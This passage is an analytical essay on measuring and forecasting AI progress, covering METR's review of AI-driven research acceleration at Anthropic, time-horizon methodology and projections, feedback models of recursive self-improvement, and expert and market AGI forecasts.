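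Agents with ongoing jobs might supply more valuable training data, such as a record of whether anyone paid for Mollick's newsletter. No large developer has said it trains on such outcomes.

The companies' disclosures mostly cover whose data they may use. By 2025 OpenAI's published policy allowed it to train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and Anthropic had begun asking consumers to choose. Both excluded business customers by default, so much of the most skilled work that passes through these systems stays out of training. Neither company has said how much its users' data improves its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which better AI leads to more data, which leads to better AI, but it lists the share of research spending that goes on data among the biggest unknowns. Developers certainly train on users'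 data, but nobody outside the companies can say whether this matters much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on research labour comes from an investigation that Anthropic invited and METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

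METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

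That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it covers newer models. METR adds that the index may overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

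The faster pace could have causes other than AI, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't one of them. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

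Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, or much else. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give rivals a roadmap.

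His argument is reasonable, and it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. One reason to trust that judgment is that METR's team, according to Zvi, had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers weren't confirming their own prediction. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it, so even the full text might not settle the matter.

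The finding bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed an earlier warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

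### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI said on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", The Indian Express reports.

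Anthropic's index of its AI research estimates that Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised the part that Claude led. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and much less through contributions it makes on its own.

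Other measures are more striking but provide weaker evidence. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

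The most careful attempt to estimate research output from such numbers is by Thomas Kwa of METR. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this isn't eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. He says some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is also easy to doubt, since people write more throwaway code when it takes little effort.

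### Why twelve times can mean two times

Employees can be right that AI makes them 12 times as fast at much of their work and METR can be right that the company moves only twice as fast. Take a research project that needs 100 hours, and suppose that AI makes 60 of those hours ten times faster and leaves the other 40 unchanged. The 60 hours shrink to 6, so the project takes 46 hours instead of 100:

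Overall speed-up = 1 / (0.40 + 0.60/10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

Making the AI much better at the same 60 hours hardly helps. If it did them instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, which is a speed-up of 2.5. To go beyond that, AI has to help with the remaining work:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
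| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

With a gain of 12 times, AI would need to cover about 55% of the work to double the overall pace.

The formula is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that people keep doing the same project with the same mix of tasks. A researcher who can get code with little effort can try ideas she wouldn't otherwise have had time for. A commenter on Kwa's post reported that his team could test more product ideas, but that about the same share turned out to be good. Testing more ideas at the same success rate produces more good ones, but each test also uses chips and somebody's attention, which are both scarce.

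### When a speed-up feeds itself

A research team that works twice as fast gets to the next model sooner, but that alone doesn't make the team after it faster still. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues work out when it would. They measure algorithmic efficiency, which is high when a developer needs little computing to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse, because people find the easy ones first. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. In simplified notation:

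Total feedback = a + b × c

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the yearly output of new improvements. The gain also raises AI capability by *c* percent, and each 1% gain in capability raises the output of improvements by *b* percent. The total effect is therefore *a* + *bc*, holding the number of researchers and chips constant. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, and the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, improvements continue but the growth rate falls.

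Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so by the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient, the growth rate has dropped to 40% of what it was (100 to the power of 0.8 − 1). If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and the same hundredfold improvement raises the growth rate by 74%. A moderate change in how much AI helps can determine whether growth slows or accelerates. These three values are invented, but the direct effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so AI's contribution would have to make up the rest for the total to reach 1.

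Bottlenecks can also weaken that contribution. Experiments need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If agents propose experiments faster than the company can run them, some experiments will have to wait. Revenue matters again because it buys more chips, but building data centres takes longer than writing programs. People could also become a bottleneck if AI lacks the judgement to choose good research directions.

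Some gains have a fixed limit. If a piece of software uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with designing a new architecture. This could produce what they call a growth spurt, a period of fast progress that ends when the parts AI can't improve limit further progress.

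A self-sustaining loop could also stay narrow. It only requires AI to get better at improving AI, a task in which software can check many of the results. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could then improve faster and faster without the same acceleration in the broader abilities that most jobs need. A developer might have AI that excels at AI engineering long before it has AI that can run an office, although the first might eventually find a way to build the second.

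### Whether the November report changes the verdict

In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They calculated that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they estimated that each point had raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Research productivity doubles every eight points at 9% and every five points at 15%. They called the calculation rough and said the 9% figure seemed to be rising.

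METR's report makes that conclusion less certain. The 9% is an average that includes older and weaker coding agents, while METR examined Anthropic's latest internal models. It found that they affected the company's pace more than METR's team had expected. It also saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

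But the report doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. That would take more than a doubled pace, because each new model would have to raise the pace further without extra people or chips. Anthropic has added plenty of both. Its headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, and its computing grew too, though no faster than before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. Progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if enough workers share it. Recursive gain requires a system to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work.

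Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR could not establish whether it compounds. To find out, researchers would need to know how much each of Anthropic's recent models added to research productivity, after allowing for the extra staff and chips. METR saw data on all of these, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

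## Projecting a measured trend

Researchers who forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability usually start by fitting a line to past systems' scores on a measure of ability and extending it to that level. They then consider what could make progress speed up or slow down. The measure they use most is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

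The hours in a time horizon measure only how hard a task is, based on how long it takes a person. People often misread a 40-hour horizon as meaning that a model can work alone for 40 hours or do everything a person does in a week. The model may need ten minutes or several days for a task that takes a person a week, and METR's tasks come mostly from software.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first timed people with the right expertise on each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need two, four and eight hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. If nobody succeeded, the researchers estimated the length. The original suite had 170 tasks, by Witkin's count, ranging from single steps that take a few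 seconds to projects that take more than a day.

Each model then attempted the same tasks, and METR recorded how often it succeeded. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% to near zero. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten to twenty:

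ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (ln H − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a chance of 80% means odds of four to one. H is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals H the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even. The steepness, k, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of H and k that best fit the results.

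The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, which leads to:

80% horizon = H / 4^(1/k)

Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is 10.7 times the second, so k was about 0.585. Halving a task's length multiplied the model's odds of success by 1.5.

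| Length of task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 h 38 min | 0.67 | 40% |
| 4 h 49 min | 1 | 50% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 h 12 min | 2.25 | 69% |
| 27 min | 4 | 80% |

Somebody who needed this model to succeed four times in five could have trusted it with only half an hour's work, though the headline figure alone might have led them to give it an afternoon's. Marcus makes this complaint about METR's whole chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, saying that a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliability and that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

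The formula gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. These figures are hard to believe, because METR (2025) had already reported that earlier, weaker models almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes. The curve is a reasonable summary near its middle but unreliable at its ends, so estimating a 99% horizon requires testing a great many short tasks directly.

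### How fast the horizon has grown

Horizons that double at a constant rate form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The doubling time between two models is the months between their releases divided by the number of doublings. The horizons in this table are all from the older suites and come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Models | Horizon | Months apart | Doubling time |
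|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (December 2024) | 4 min to 40 min | 21 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 min to 3 h | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 h to 12 h | 6 | 3 months |

METR fits one line to many models, which is safer than comparing pairs, but the estimated doubling time still depends heavily on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got 196 days (just over six months) for the full series, but 89 days for models since 2024 alone.

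The apparent acceleration in the last row of the table may be noise. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. The doubling time in that row would be 8 months if the true horizon was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

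Small decisions in the analysis also began to affect the results more. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

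### The new suite of November 2026

METR needed harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, includes results from a new suite that has them. The suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people on tasks that depend on judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

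The horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is rounded and second-hand, and the projections below treat it as 40 hours.

Longer tasks show more clearly where a strong model starts to fail, but their lengths rely more on estimates, because timing people on them is slow and expensive. For the original suite, METR paid the people it timed $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses. At that rate, three attempts at one month-long task would cost between $24,000 and $48,000 in basic pay, and some of those people would probably give up.

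The new result also allows a rough check on the old forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025. If horizons had kept to the long-run trend and doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached about five hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. The reported figure is eight times that, so the trend greatly underestimated the result, although the comparison is loose because the two horizons were measured on different suites.

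### From a working week to a working year

Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours (50 weeks at 40 hours) takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings. METR plots models by release date, so the count starts in early September 2026, with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November update | 20.3 | May 2028 |
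| 4 months | The figure in common use before it | 22.6 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | The long-run trend of 2019–2025 | 39.5 | December 2029 |

An error in the starting value has a fairly small effect on the projected dates. If the horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the models need one extra doubling, and the first date moves from May to late August 2028. If the starting value is ten times too high, correcting it adds a year at the fastest rate and nearly two at the slowest.

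The success rate matters more. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell as gradually with task length as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon would be 40 hours divided by 10.7, or about 3.7 hours. A 2,000-hour horizon at 80% would then arrive in May 2029, a year later than at 50%. Newer models' success rates may fall more steeply, though. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and its 50% horizon was about 16 hours. With that fourfold ratio, the delay would be about seven months.

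All these dates assume that the observed doubling time will stay constant, which isn't guaranteed. The first projection would shrink from 20 months to 16 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and grow to 26 if each took 10% more.

The doubling time could get shorter or longer. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten it, which is partly why the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. But past progress came with rapidly growing spending. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that money and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Spending can't keep multiplying forever, and if it levels off before AI can compensate, the doubling time will lengthen.

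A 2,000-hour horizon is also easy to overestimate. It would mean that a model succeeds half the time on well-specified projects that take a specialist a year. But an accountant's year consists mostly of tasks that take hours or days, along with phone calls and clients who change their minds. A model with a far shorter horizon could do many of those tasks. Even with a 2,000-hour horizon in software, a model could still be very bad at dealing with clients.

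### A second measure, with no stopwatch

Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, in much the same way as METR calculates the horizon. Each model gets an ability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and an S-shaped curve converts the gap between them into an expected score. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' results. A benchmark counts as hard if only the strongest models do well on it.

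This lets Epoch combine tests that no person has ever taken, but it leaves the scale without a human reference point, so the scores don't show how a model compares with an accountant, for example. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

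The two measures agree quite well on speed. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The ECI rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which implies 3.2 doublings, or one about every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. This isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

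METR's chart and the ECI agree less about individual models. Mythos Preview alarmed many people in the spring because it nearly went off the top of METR's chart, but Marcus points out that it was not far from the trend on the ECI. A single score can also hide differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch's maths version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The software score is more relevant to someone who plans to hand over programming work.

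Any speed-up in progress also seems to depend on the subject. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get no external tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

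### Clean tasks and a few people with stopwatches

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores every answer. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents, it rarely has to manage limited resources, and its environment changes only when the model acts on it. The researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 such features and compared the messier half with the cleaner half. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

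METR replies that success rose at a similar pace on both halves, so messiness seems to shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. If so, the projection still holds, but with later dates. If messy tasks cut every horizon to a tenth, for example, each date would come 3.3 doublings later, or one year at 3.6 months per doubling. But Kwa and colleagues tested models released only up to early 2025. Developers have since put much more effort into training on verifiable tasks, and the gap between clean and messy work may have widened.

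Witkin also criticizes the human timings. Most tasks on the original chart came from a set of 97, for which METR had 286 successful human attempts, about three per task. The people were few and came mainly from METR employees' professional contacts, which makes them a poor sample of the world's programmers. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it also gave bonuses for speed.

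These faults affect the doubling time less than the horizons. If METR's people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice what it should be, but the ratios between horizons, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested this in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

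Changing the starting point by a factor of 2.3, from 40 hours to 17 or 92, shifts the projected date for reaching a working year by a little over four months at the fastest rate. METR's method also ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those failures raised the time horizons by 28–47%.

One possible bias could still change the doubling time. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, they will have finished sooner than the people who did the short tasks would have. A task marked as ten hours might then really belong at twenty, while the one-hour tasks stay where they are. That would squeeze the top of the scale and make progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. (AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so somebody should check that too.)

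### Hours are not units of ability

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that AI ability has no scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one can't say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. Benchmarks can rank models, but they can't show how much better one is than another.

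METR developed the time horizon partly to escape this problem, since an hour of a specialist's work means more to most people than a percentage on a test. But an hour doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability either. The chart shows going from one-hour to two-hour tasks as the same size step as going from 100 hours to 200, because both are doublings. The first step may require a model to learn to plan, while the second may require hardly anything new, because whoever can manage a 100-hour project can usually manage a 200-hour one.

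On METR's logarithmic chart, a model with a 40-hour time horizon is two-thirds of the way from one minute to 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. Measured in hours, it has covered 2% of the distance. Neither figure is more correct, so the claim that AI is "two-thirds of the way" to a year's work mostly reflects the choice of a logarithmic scale.

Lewis's objection weakens the projected dates less than it weakens such fractions. The dates depend only on the line staying straight on one particular chart, which anyone can check as new models come out, even if equal steps on the chart aren't equal gains in ability. The objection does apply when people treat a date for 2,000 hours as a date for AI that outperforms everyone. The ECI has the same weakness, since a gain of five points near the top of the scale could matter enormously to users or hardly at all.

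### What happens on the companies' own work

Naam thinks the charts don't match how AI performs on more practical work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds on research tasks inside their companies, and from those figures he calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR's hours gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

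Part of the gap comes from the people in the comparison. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the code, and Naam grants that an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the work, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold, but the remaining factor of three or four is about what one would expect from messier tasks.

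His claim about growth matters more for a projection, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports success rates for two ranges of task length. If each range is treated as a single length at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
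| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon, calculated | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, calculated | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

On this calculation, Naam is right that the 80% horizon barely moved, but the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's. The agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length got flatter.

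One explanation is that models fail some real tasks for reasons unrelated to length, which may include a researcher's poor description or a broken tool. If one task in four is impossible as given, even a perfect model succeeds only 75% of the time, and its 80% horizon is zero. Naam adjusts for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and says his conclusions hold. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

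If the trend in the table's 50% row continues, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about November 2030, two and a half years later than in the fastest projection from METR's data. At the 80% row's rate, reaching 2,000 hours takes twenty years. The twenty-year figure is extremely sensitive to small changes in the results, because both 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. If the agents had succeeded on 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and the projection would have been eight years instead of twenty.

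Another limitation of OpenAI's data is that its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. The researchers are likely to assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The data could also overstate progress if researchers learn which tasks the agents fail at and stop assigning them. A company could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by setting aside a few hundred real tasks, with all their ambiguities and missing files, and giving the same ones to each new model.

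## Using expert and market forecasts

A measured trend can give a date for a 2,000-hour time horizon, but not for AI that outperforms people at everything. Forecasts of that depend on human judgment, which researchers collect in surveys and panels, and which websites and betting markets combine into continuously updated estimates. The best-known dates range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered, when they answered, what event they had in mind and what they assumed.

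### Four sources and their dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. After it removed those invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

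The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest forecast dates for AGI, collected in April and May 2026.

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the entries into one. Its July 2026 list of AGI questions includes one on "weakly general AI" and one on the "first general AI system", each with nearly 2,000 forecasters. The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for the scenario AI 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives new forecasts.

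| Source | Date asked | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | The 2023 survey, with a median of 2047, gave 10% by 2027 |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | The 2023 survey, with a median of 2116, gave 10% by 2037 |
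| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | Experts: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a conversation test, two exams and a video game | August 2028 | The list gives only a date |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": a harder conversation test, harder exams, and building a model car | October 2032 | The list gives only a date |
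| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The institute's panel counts a system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher arrives roughly when a company with the best human research team in the world would rather fire that whole team than give up its AI researchers.

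### A median with a condition

Someone who sees "2050" in the table could easily report that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050. They don't. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and gave 2050 as the midpoint only for the case in which it does. The overall chance is the product of the two:

Chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The same sum gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. An even overall chance requires 62.5% on the conditional scale, because 0.80 × 0.625 is 0.50. That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median falls in about 2057. (This is an approximation. The person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.)

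The panel's question also asks when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects a system to meet the definition in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. In an earlier question of this kind, the institute asked what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for the world at the end of 2030, and it first presented the answers as the chances of those scenarios. A forecast that 30% of panellists will choose "rapid progress" doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 30% chance. After critics explained the error, the institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*.

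The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts on a different condition, which is that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that condition, and that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.70 × 60%, or 42%, which is less than even. A slowdown is a real possibility, since Amodei and Altman are both calling for limits on the pace of AI development.

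### Every task or every occupation

According to its account of the survey's method, AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. The forecast date was 2042 for the first question and 2098 for the second.

These answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts is unsure why, though it thinks the definitions and the phrasing play a part. My guess is that "task" suggests something short, like translating a letter, while "occupation" suggests everything a nurse or a judge deals with in a year.
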